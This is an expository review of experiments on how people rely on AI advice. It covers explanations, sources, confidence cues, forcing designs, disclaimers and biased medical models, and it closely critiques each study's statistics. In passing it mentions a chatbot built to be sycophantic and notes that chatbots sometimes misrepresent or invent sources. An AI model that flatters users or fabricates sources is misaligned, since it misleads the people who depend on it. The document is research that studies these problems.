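| | Right answers accepted | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visual puzzles** | | | |
| AI's answer and written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| AI's answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| **Logic questions** | | | |
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
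| AI's answer and its own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| AI's answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| AI's answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students without AI solved 24.6% of the visual puzzles. The four groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them, so giving students more information than the AI's answer did not detectably improve their scores.

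The largest gap was in error recovery, where people who saw probabilities corrected 30 of 80 errors and people who saw written explanations corrected 13. But across the four groups with AI, the differences were not quite statistically significant (p = .055). Error recovery also requires finding the right panel among the remaining seven. Unaided students solved only a quarter of the puzzles, so many who rightly distrusted the AI would still have chosen a wrong answer, and a low recovery rate doesn't necessarily mean the explanations were persuasive.

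On the logic questions, the AI's own explanations raised accuracy to 72.5%, significantly higher than in any other group. Only this group beat the 60% it could have scored by always copying the AI. People who saw the explanations accepted a larger share of the AI's right answers and corrected a larger share of its errors than people who saw the answer alone. If the explanations had only made people more willing to accept the AI's answers, they would have corrected fewer errors. The explanations must therefore have helped people judge the AI's answer or solve the question themselves.

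Even so, people in this group left more than half of the errors uncorrected. Marusich and colleagues also mention a 2025 experiment with LSAT questions that turned out less well. People were 10% more accurate with a language model's help, but they still did 4% worse than the model alone.

### A repeated statistic and different AI systems

Cohen and colleagues report the same test result (H = 22.30, p < .001) for error recovery and accuracy on the logic questions. H measures how far apart the groups are compared with the variation within them. The two measures are unlikely to give exactly the same H, and the reported value looks plausible only for accuracy.

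The error-recovery test on the visual puzzles also involved 80 people who each saw four wrong answers. Error recovery there differed by about 21 percentage points between the highest and lowest groups, and H was 7.59. The gap on the logic questions was 20 points, so one would expect a similar H, close to the 7.8 needed for significance. H would reach 22.30 only if almost everyone had corrected exactly one or two errors. As a value for accuracy, 22.30 matches the variation one would expect from ten questions.

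The accuracy result therefore stands, but the evidence on error recovery is weaker than the paper suggests. The group that saw the AI's explanations corrected 38 of 80 errors, compared with 22 for the group that saw only the answer, so some improvement is likely. The group that saw the expert's explanations corrected 29, and the difference between that group and the AI explanation group could easily be due to chance.

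The visual experiment has a different problem, because the groups did not all see answers from the same AI. Claude produced the answers that came with written explanations, and DCNet produced those that came with probabilities. The researchers selected ten puzzles separately for each group so that each system gave six right answers and four wrong ones. Claude's errors may have been harder to spot than DCNet's, or occurred on harder puzzles. The gap in error recovery (16.2% versus 37.5%) could therefore exist even if explanations and probabilities worked equally well.

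ChatGPT-5 supplied all the answers to the logic questions, so the groups there are easier to compare. But all the evidence on errors comes from four questions, which may not be typical, and no group worked without AI.

The paper's title and emphasis have changed. It first appeared as *The Persuasion Paradox* and later as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, and the current version has the subtitle *Different Strategies for Different Tasks*. The original title fits the three-step experiment, in which people became more confident without becoming more accurate, but not the logic questions, where explanations improved accuracy more than anything else the researchers tried. The current version describes the advantage of probabilities on visual puzzles as only descriptive and concludes that no kind of help is best for every task.

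### Probabilities as an alternative

People can use a probability to judge how much to trust an answer without being given a reason for it. This can help only if the AI tends to be less certain when it is wrong. DCNet often spread its probabilities over several panels, so students could see that it was unsure. For the logic questions, the probabilities came from asking ChatGPT-5 how confident it was in each option, and it often gave high probabilities to wrong answers. So it is unsurprising that students who saw these probabilities did no better than students who saw only the answer.

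People may also make poor use of informative probabilities. After the experiment, Cohen and colleagues applied a rule to the visual puzzles. They used the AI's answer if DCNet's first choice was more than 10 percentage points more probable than its second, and the student's answer otherwise.

The rule would have scored 69.5%, against 60.5% for the students, who had seen the same probabilities. It corrected 31.2% of the errors, slightly fewer than the students did, but accepted 95.0% of the right answers. The students had evidently rejected many answers in which DCNet was clearly confident and right. The researchers set the 10-point limit before looking at the students' results, but they tested the rule on only ten puzzles.

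*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test at Google DeepMind, in which people and an AI checked whether 1,918 sentences written by chatbots were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences about which the AI was least certain, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The improvement was significant, but it is probably slightly larger than it would be on new data, because the researchers chose the certainty cutoff using the same data.

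Showing people the AI's confidence worked less well than using it to divide the work. In a further round on the uncertain sentences, people who saw the AI's verdict and confidence did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. Adding its reasoning didn't solve this. Overall accuracy improved only when people saw quotations from websites along with the search results, but not the AI's verdict or reasoning. They were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided people, and did no worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

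This benefit disappeared in a later round, after people had gained experience and become considerably more accurate without help. The quotations no longer improved accuracy, and the version with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now reduced it.

Other evidence on expressing uncertainty is mixed. According to the research survey in *PaperTrail* (2026), marking the words a model is unsure about reduced overreliance in one experiment, but it often took people longer and didn't reliably help them follow good advice and reject bad advice. An experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that people felt surer of their decisions when the AI was more certain, but explanations didn't affect their confidence. An AI that is confident but wrong can therefore make people overconfident even if it doesn't explain its answer.

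### Does checkability explain the difference between tasks?

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations worked better on logic questions because the questions are also in words. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate it back into shapes and positions. The explanation would then be like the written steps through a maze, which contained the right information in an inconvenient form.

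But the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain. If Claude wrote that every row contained the same number of shapes, a student could check this by counting. Checking an explanation of a logic question often requires the same kind of reasoning as answering the question. Fok and Weld had classified explanations of LSAT answers as uncheckable, so a prediction based on their classification would have been wrong.

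The type of task also can't explain the differences among the logic groups. The AI's and the expert's explanations were both in words and covered the same questions, yet accuracy differed by 17 percentage points.

The prompts described in the appendix suggest another reason. For the visual puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain only the answer it chose. For the logic questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 to write one or two sentences about each of the four options and showed students the text unedited. Students who received the AI's explanations therefore seem to have read about the right answer even when the AI recommended a different one.

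This resembles Fok and Weld's maze with paths to all three exits, where a reader can compare the options instead of inspecting only the one the AI prefers. If being able to compare options explains the good result, their conjecture about the maze was right, even though they classified LSAT explanations as uncheckable. The experiments would then also have compared two kinds of explanation as much as two kinds of task.

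*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a rival account, in which explanations help when they add information that people lack. In a reanalysis of the review experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the explanations contained little useful information that people didn't already have. ChatGPT-5's remarks on the logic questions may have told students something new about the options, so this account also fits those results. The experiment can't distinguish it from checkability, because nobody measured how much students could verify or how much they already knew.

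To test these accounts fairly, researchers would need to measure checkability before they know whether an explanation improves decisions. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure that could serve this purpose. They ask raters whether an AI's answer is right, with and without its explanation. They then sort the answers into four types, according to whether the AI was right and whether raters without the explanation had judged it correctly. The score is the average share of correct judgments that raters make with the explanation, counting all four types equally:

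score = ¼ (a + b + c + d)

Here a and b are the shares for right answers that raters without the explanation had accepted and rejected, respectively, and c and d are the same shares for wrong answers. Someone who accepts everything judges all the right answers correctly and all the wrong ones incorrectly, and so scores 0.5 however often the AI is right.

For three small language models, explanations of mathematics answers scored between 0.73 and 0.78, and explanations of factual answers between 0.62 and 0.69. More capable models tended to score lower, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to detect. Making the explanations simpler or better organised didn't reliably help. Rewording the least confident ones to sound unsure didn't reliably help either, and worked no better than making every explanation sound unsure.

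New information did help. Explanations of mathematics answers became easier to judge after a model compared them with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out inconsistencies. This comparison did not help with factual answers, which became easier to judge only when a stronger model checked the individual claims and marked the doubtful ones.

The raters in these tests were mostly language models, and the evidence from people is limited. In one study, 19 students working with 40 mathematics problems correctly judged 83.6% of the answers without explanations and 80.9% with them. The students could evidently check most of the answers themselves, so the explanations could help little.

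Researchers could use such a score to predict results instead of explaining them afterwards. One group would rate explanations of visual puzzles and logic questions, some covering only the AI's choice and others every option. A second group would then make decisions using the same explanations. If checkability is what matters, the explanations with the highest scores should help most in both tasks, whether they use words or pictures.

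## Chatbot answers with explanations, sources and warnings

In the maze experiments, people caught more errors when an explanation let them check the AI's answer quickly. A chatbot can also help people check its answers by linking to web pages that confirm or refute them. But opening a link takes effort, and people may trust an answer just because it has links. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared links with written explanations on questions that most people can't answer from memory.

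The researchers began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT while talking through their decisions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and in nine of those the participant ended up agreeing with it. Participants mentioned explanations, contradictions and sources as reasons for trusting or doubting an answer, so the researchers tested all three in a larger experiment.

In that experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from Theta, an invented AI that the researchers described as similar to ChatGPT. They based the questions on facts from children's books of surprising trivia and kept only the 12 that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. Since guessing would be right half the time, people's intuition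 tends to be wrong on these questions.

Every participant saw four right and four wrong answers. One right and one wrong answer appeared alone, another pair had an explanation, a third had three links to sources, and the last had both. The researchers asked GPT-4o to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong one was. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and all led to real, relevant pages that mostly gave accurate information, even when they appeared under a wrong answer. Participants could open the links but agreed not to search elsewhere, and they never learned whether they had been right.

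### Agreement, accuracy and confidence

The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first two.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence when Theta was right (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence when Theta was wrong (1 to 7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
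| Overall accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| d' | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Without sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, which makes d' negative. This reflects the choice of questions, since the wrong answers were the ones people already found plausible. It doesn't mean chatbot users generally do worse than chance.

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 4.6 percentage points when there were no sources, which could be chance, and by 8.7 points when there were sources. A rise in both comparisons is harder to dismiss. People also rated the explanations for wrong answers about as highly as those for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7, without sources). Explanations also left people with fewer questions. When Theta was wrong and gave only its answer, 65% of people wrote a follow-up question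 they would have liked to ask, compared with 28% when it added an explanation.

Sources were more useful. On their own, they lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points and raised acceptance of right ones by 6. Kim and colleagues count the rise as a benefit, although it was not statistically significant. But the effect of sources did differ significantly between right and wrong answers (p = .002), which is evidence of better discernment and not just greater caution.

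Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of right answers again but removed most of the protection against wrong ones. If these rates held elsewhere, sources alone would lead to more correct decisions only when the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. Most chatbots are right more often than that on ordinary questions, but people's own intuition is also better on those questions, so the acceptance rates would probably differ.

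### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of GPT-4o's 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, GPT-4o wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put just under half of South Americans in Brazil. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction.

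People accepted the wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself (p = .002). With no explanation, they accepted it 73.2% of the time. Kim and colleagues say in their introduction that contradictory explanations led to less overreliance than no explanation, but a gap of 3.5 points could easily be chance. The contradictions seem to have cancelled the persuasive effect of the explanations without making people more careful than they would have been with no explanation.

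A contradiction can protect readers because they can notice it without knowing the subject. These three contradictions also showed which statement to believe. Someone who reads that skin contains more water than the lungs, and then that skin is 64% water and the lungs 83%, can compare the unsupported claim with the figures. In effect, such an explanation is accidentally two-sided. A plain "yes" followed by a plain "no" would also reveal a problem but wouldn't help the reader choose.

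Even so, seven in ten people accepted the wrong answer. The explanations were short, and Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to spot the contradictions. Most participants in the study by Park and colleagues did notice contradictions, but the researchers had asked them about errors. Kim and colleagues didn't ask about errors, which may be why contradictions had only a modest effect in their study.

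The result also comes from only three questions, which may have differed from the other nine in ways unrelated to the contradictions. Contradictions appeared in only a quarter of the wrong explanations, so readers had no such warning for the rest. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, which would help people notice more of them but wouldn't help when the argument for a false answer is consistent.

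### Links that people don't open

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source link, while 45 opened at least one every time links appeared. Overall, participants opened a link in about 26% of the cases where links were available. The figure was 64% in the earlier sessions, when a researcher was watching, so experiments under observation probably overstate how often people check sources.

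| Share of correct decisions | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No links shown | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Links shown, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| At least one link opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

People chose whether to open a link, so the last two rows compare different people and different questions. Those who opened links may have been more careful or more doubtful to begin with. Still, unopened links did not seem to make people accept more wrong answers. Accuracy was slightly higher with unopened links than with no links, though that difference could be chance.

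Links seem to have made many people more confident even when they didn't open them. When Theta was right and gave no explanation, adding links raised average confidence by almost one point on the seven-point scale, yet people opened a link in only 28% of these cases. If the whole increase came from those cases, confidence in them would have had to rise by more than three points, which is unlikely. Confidence also rose by half a point when Theta was wrong, even though the linked pages would mostly have contradicted its answer.

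Even people who opened a link accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. When a link leads to an encyclopedia entry or a table of populations, readers still have to find the relevant fact and perhaps do a calculation. A chatbot could save them some of that work by quoting the passage, and quotations from websites helped people at first in the sentence-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), some earlier studies found that people engage more with evidence when a chatbot builds it into the answer, for example with a button that opens it on the spot.

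*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations of this kind in chatbots that answer questions about data. A floating window showed the steps and results of the analysis behind a claim. In one experiment, people judged correct claims to be more accurate with these citations than with no explanation. In another, people judged incorrect claims to be less accurate with the citations than with no explanation or with the code for the analysis. Together, these results suggest that the citations improved discernment, although participants rated claims and did not make decisions based on them.

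Sources can help only if they are more accurate than the answer they accompany. Kim and colleagues assigned Theta its wrong answers and attached mostly accurate pages, so anyone who read them carefully could find the mistake. A real chatbot may give a wrong answer because it relied on an inaccurate page, and its link would then appear to confirm the error. *When Should I Trust This?* points out that chatbots also sometimes misrepresent their sources or invent them.

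### The confidence that readers infer

A reader who doesn't check an answer can still try to judge from the text how likely it is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. In the main experiments, 301 people each read a language model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

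The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which readers never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option relative to the others. For trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability assigned to "true".

They scored both sets of probabilities in two ways. Calibration error shows whether the probabilities are too high or too low. To calculate it, the researchers put answers with similar stated probabilities into groups, took the gap between the average probability and the share of right answers in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

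calibration error = Σ (n/N) × |average stated probability − share right|

Here n is the number of answers in a group and N is the total number of answers. If people give a group of answers a 90% chance of being right and 60% of them are right, that group's error is 0.30.

The other score, the area under the curve (AUC), measures discernment. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives both scores for the models, for people who read ordinary explanations, and for people who read explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence.

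| | Model's own confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2: calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o: calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5: AUC | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2: AUC | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o: AUC | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.59, or a d' of about 0.3). The models' AUCs were about 0.75 to 0.78 (a d' of roughly 1), so the models had useful information about their likely errors that their explanations did not convey.

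On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy, partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. This lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 85% on a broad sample of trivia to 63% on the questions readers saw, and readers had no reason to expect so many hard ones. The selection of questions affects calibration error much more directly than discernment, so the low AUC is more worrying.

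### Longer explanations and uncertain wording

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the explanations while keeping the answers the same. They had the models generate explanations containing "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", in three lengths: long, short, or only the confidence phrase. For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and about 9 words.

Readers thought the same answers were more likely to be correct with long explanations than with short ones, and with short explanations than with only a phrase about confidence, such as "I am sure". The evidence for both effects is strong. But the longer text did not make readers better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone, and there was moderate evidence of no difference between them. Both figures are low partly because the phrases appeared regardless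 of the model's real confidence, so "I am sure" often accompanied a doubtful answer.

The phrases also had a clear effect. Readers gave lower probabilities when the model wrote that it was not sure, so people understand such wording. To estimate what would happen if the wording tracked the model's confidence, the researchers reanalyzed only the ratings for which the two matched. The last column of the table shows that calibration and discernment both improve for all three models.

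But no reader used a chatbot that adjusted its wording this way. The researchers also chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to get the best scores on the same data, so a new experiment would probably show a smaller gain. For GPT-3.5, the improvement is a little more than half as large when averaged over all the cut-offs they tried. This is a cautious estimate because the average includes some poor cut-offs. A further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less certain, gave similar results.

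Better discernment did not lead to better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording could help them see which answers to doubt, but few knew enough to find a better one. In ordinary life they could look the question up, ask someone else or put off the decision, so a warning might help more than it did here.

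The tests by Zhu and colleagues leave doubt about whether matched wording works well with people. Even if it does, it can help only as far as the model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results for factual questions and found that AUCs for models' confidence mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In one of its examples, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

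### Making people think before they accept

Uncertain wording leaves readers to decide whether to think harder. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) instead tried to make people think harder. They borrowed cognitive forcing functions from medicine, where a checklist or compulsory pause interrupts a doctor's first impression as the doctor makes a decision.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to remove and what to use instead, and estimated the change in carbohydrates and flavour. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested removing something else. Participants could catch this mistake by looking closely at the plate.

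Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, which made them click to see the suggestion, answer alone first, or wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image. Results did not differ significantly among the three designs, so the table combines them. The table covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
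|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but this undid less than half of the harm. In cases the AI got wrong, people who used these designs still did far worse than people who had no AI.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the extra caution also led people to reject some good advice. From the figures in the table, people must have accepted about 72% of right suggestions when these appeared immediately and about 67% with the forcing designs. This five-point drop is smaller than the 16-point drop for wrong suggestions, so discernment may have improved somewhat. But because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, the effects of the two drops on overall accuracy nearly cancelled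 out.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Across the experiment, people tended to do worse when the AI was wrong if they trusted the system more or were more eager to use it.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that the designs helped people who enjoy mental effort more than people who don't, but the evidence for this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, the designs raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effort and from 3% to 6% among the others. The gains in spotting the right ingredient to remove were much closer, from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy effort and from 9% to 26% among the others.

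### A disclaimer, highlighted doubts and a missing answer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways of reducing overreliance on a language model. The 400 participants worked on two difficult LSAT logic questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two glass jars. For each question, they answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common, and participants could earn a small bonus for accuracy.

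One group saw ordinary advice, with an answer and an explanation. A second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words the model had given a low probability, in red if below about 37% and in pink if below about 61%. The fourth group got an argument that never stated its answer, so they had to work out which option it supported. For the jars, the advice left out the final calculation.

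The next table gives the results for the logic questions, limited to cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

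All three measures reduced overreliance by 12 to 19 points. Highlighting and implicit answers also seemed to make people reject more correct advice. With highlighting, people rejected 48% of it instead of 34%, but neither this increase nor the smaller one for implicit answers was statistically significant. None of the measures significantly changed final accuracy compared with ordinary advice.

The disclaimer worked best. People who saw it adopted less of the wrong advice and no less of the right advice, and the ratio of right to wrong advice adopted rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04). But Bo and colleagues appear to have used one-sided tests, because they report p = .5 where two rates are identical. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about .08 for the disclaimer. The result also comes from only two logic questions, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jars.

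In the jar experiment, people used the AI's advice less often when it left out the answer, even where it would have helped. With ordinary advice, they moved their estimate at least slightly towards the AI's in 91% of cases where this would have helped and in 85% of cases where it wouldn't. When they had to do the last calculation themselves, the figures fell to 67% and 57%. Almost all of this change was in the acceptance threshold, as d' stayed close to 0.3. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken to answer alone, and many evidently decided that the AI's estimate wasn't worth the effort.

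Highlighting also took people significantly longer, and they rated that advice as less accurate and less helpful. The disclaimer added the least time. In this experiment, the extra time did not improve people's judgment. Everyone had answered alone first, which is one of the forcing designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested, and the bonus gave people another reason to be careful. So the same measures might have a larger or smaller effect on someone who goes straight to a chatbot.

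Confidence was a poor guide to whether people had made the right choice. On the logic questions, they gained more confidence after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice than after doing so correctly (p = .02). Among people who had followed the AI, only those shown the disclaimer were less confident when its advice was wrong than when it was right.

### Newer tests of warnings and uncertainty cues

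Later experiments suggest that the disclaimer's success may be harder to repeat. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a preregistered test in which 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Depending on the group, a banner that stayed above the conversation disclosed only that the chatbot was an AI, warned that it was sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear), or gave that warning and described the effects sycophancy can have.

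The plain AI notice had no measurable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, but only by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and they had little effect on how much its advice influenced people. Because the sample was large, the researchers are unlikely to have missed a big effect.

Some readers may find a disclaimer reassuring. One respondent to the survey in *The Transparency Trap* (2026) said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in its information. A few comments can't show how common this reaction is, but it is one reason a warning might not make people more careful.

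Marking the individual words an AI is uncertain about can also backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), it made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at detecting errors. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighted words had seemed to make people agree less often. The increase may have occurred because marking a few words makes the unmarked ones seem reliable, though the model may be just as wrong about those.

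Marking uncertain relations between pieces of information had a different drawback, because people partly replaced independent checks with the AI's own account of where it might be wrong. They opened fewer links, searched the web less and said they relied more on the AI, including its information about uncertainty. They did not, however, agree with its answers more often.

Researchers who can check an AI's claims don't always act on their doubts either. *PaperTrail* describes an interface that splits an AI's answer about scientific papers into claims, matches each with evidence from the papers, and shows which claims have no support. When 26 researchers used it to edit AI-written text, they trusted the AI less than when they had ordinary citations, but they kept about as much of its wording. A study this small could have missed a modest change. But the participants were short of time and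 found the extra information cluttered, so even people trained to check evidence may leave a doubtful sentence in place when rewriting it is hard work.

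## Doctors given wrong or biased AI advice

Most people in these experiments were judging matters outside their own work, such as trivia, law-school puzzles or news stories. Doctors, by contrast, have years of training for the decisions they make. They can form a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, may notice when an explanation makes no medical sense, and usually have another basis for a decision if they reject the AI's answer.

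The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the university published an experiment in the medical journal JAMA that tested whether clinicians can catch a faulty model by reviewing its logic.

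### Heatmaps that exposed a biased model

The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath, and saw each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely each of three conditions was to be the cause: pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways).

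After two cases without AI, participants saw six cases with an AI's estimate for each disease. The estimates came from a standard model in three cases and, in the other three, from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example by making it predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. About half the participants also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

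Without AI, clinicians got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. The table shows how far their accuracy rose or fell from there, in percentage points.

| | Estimates only | Estimates and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps reduced the loss by 2.3 points (calculated before rounding), or about a fifth. The 95% interval runs from 2.7 points of extra harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so the heatmaps may have had no effect or may have reversed more than half of the loss. Jabbour and colleagues' conclusion that the heatmaps did not mitigate the harm is somewhat too firm. There is no sign that the heatmaps made clinicians more likely to follow the model, since that would have increased the loss with the biased model, and if anything the loss shrank.

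Spotting the bias took several steps. The university's example of a sound heatmap has colour over part of a lung, while its example from a biased model has colour over the chest bones, because the researchers had trained that model to estimate age, and bone density changes with age. A clinician had to see that the colour was in the wrong place, realise that the model was responding to something irrelevant to pneumonia, and conclude that its estimate was worthless for this patient. Since an old person may well have pneumonia, the clinician then had to ignore the estimate and start again from the other evidence.

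Some clinicians saw a highlight outside the lung and still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, although Fok and Weld gave this kind of highlight as an example of a useful warning. The survey ended in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT was released, and clinicians today may be more alert to faulty highlights.

A more direct remedy is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three diseases. On conditions where the AI tended to be wrong, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time, compared with 50% when they saw the AI's wrong predictions. None of them saw heatmaps or reasons, so the 12-point loss is the effect of wrong advice alone.

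Some participants instead saw a message that the model was leaving the decision to them, with its prediction hidden. Their accuracy partly recovered, but they left more patients who needed treatment untreated than clinicians working without AI did. They seem to have treated the missing prediction as information about the patient, although each had confirmed in advance that it was not. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, which a hospital could not do.

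### Pointing to a place or showing a similar case

In a 2024 study in the journal Radiology, Drew Prinster and colleagues compared two alternatives to heatmaps for explaining an AI's reading of an X-ray. The participants were 220 doctors, including 132 radiologists; the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor read eight chest X-rays and then saw advice from a simulated AI, which was wrong on two of them.

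Some doctors saw a box around the part of the image that supposedly justified the AI's diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of the disease the AI had named, with a statement that the patient's image resembled it. Three radiologists made both kinds of explanation by hand, so the explanations were probably better than software would have produced.

| Final diagnosis correct | Box on the image | Similar case |
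|---|---|---|
| AI right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| AI wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped when the AI was right. When it was wrong, doctors with boxes did slightly worse, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = .39). Each doctor saw only two wrong answers from the AI, so the experiment could also have missed a real difference. Even if the measured effects are accurate, doctors would do better overall with boxes as long as the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. If every wrong final diagnosis after wrong advice counts as accepting that advice, d' is about 0.74 with boxes and 0.41 with similar cases. That difference is barely larger than its margin of error, but it doesn't suggest that the boxes damaged discernment.

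Doctors' accuracy depended far more on the particular case than on the type of explanation. About half still gave the right diagnosis when the AI mistook pneumonia for congested blood vessels, but only 14% did when it reported a nodule in a patient who actually had a broken rib.

Prinster and colleagues put more weight on how quickly doctors agreed. They divided each doctor's agreement with the AI by the seconds spent on its advice, and called the result "simple trust", meaning reliance without verification. Simple trust was higher with boxes, whether the AI was right or wrong. Doctors with boxes spent about 19 seconds on the advice, compared with about 23 for the others.

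But the measure doesn't distinguish careless readers from efficient ones. Looking at a box takes less time than comparing two X-rays, and every doctor had already opened the patient's image before the advice appeared. A doctor who checks the box and agrees in 19 seconds scores higher than one who compares the X-rays just as thoroughly and agrees in 23. The experiment also had no group that saw the diagnosis without an explanation, so the results can't show whether either type of explanation was better or worse than none.

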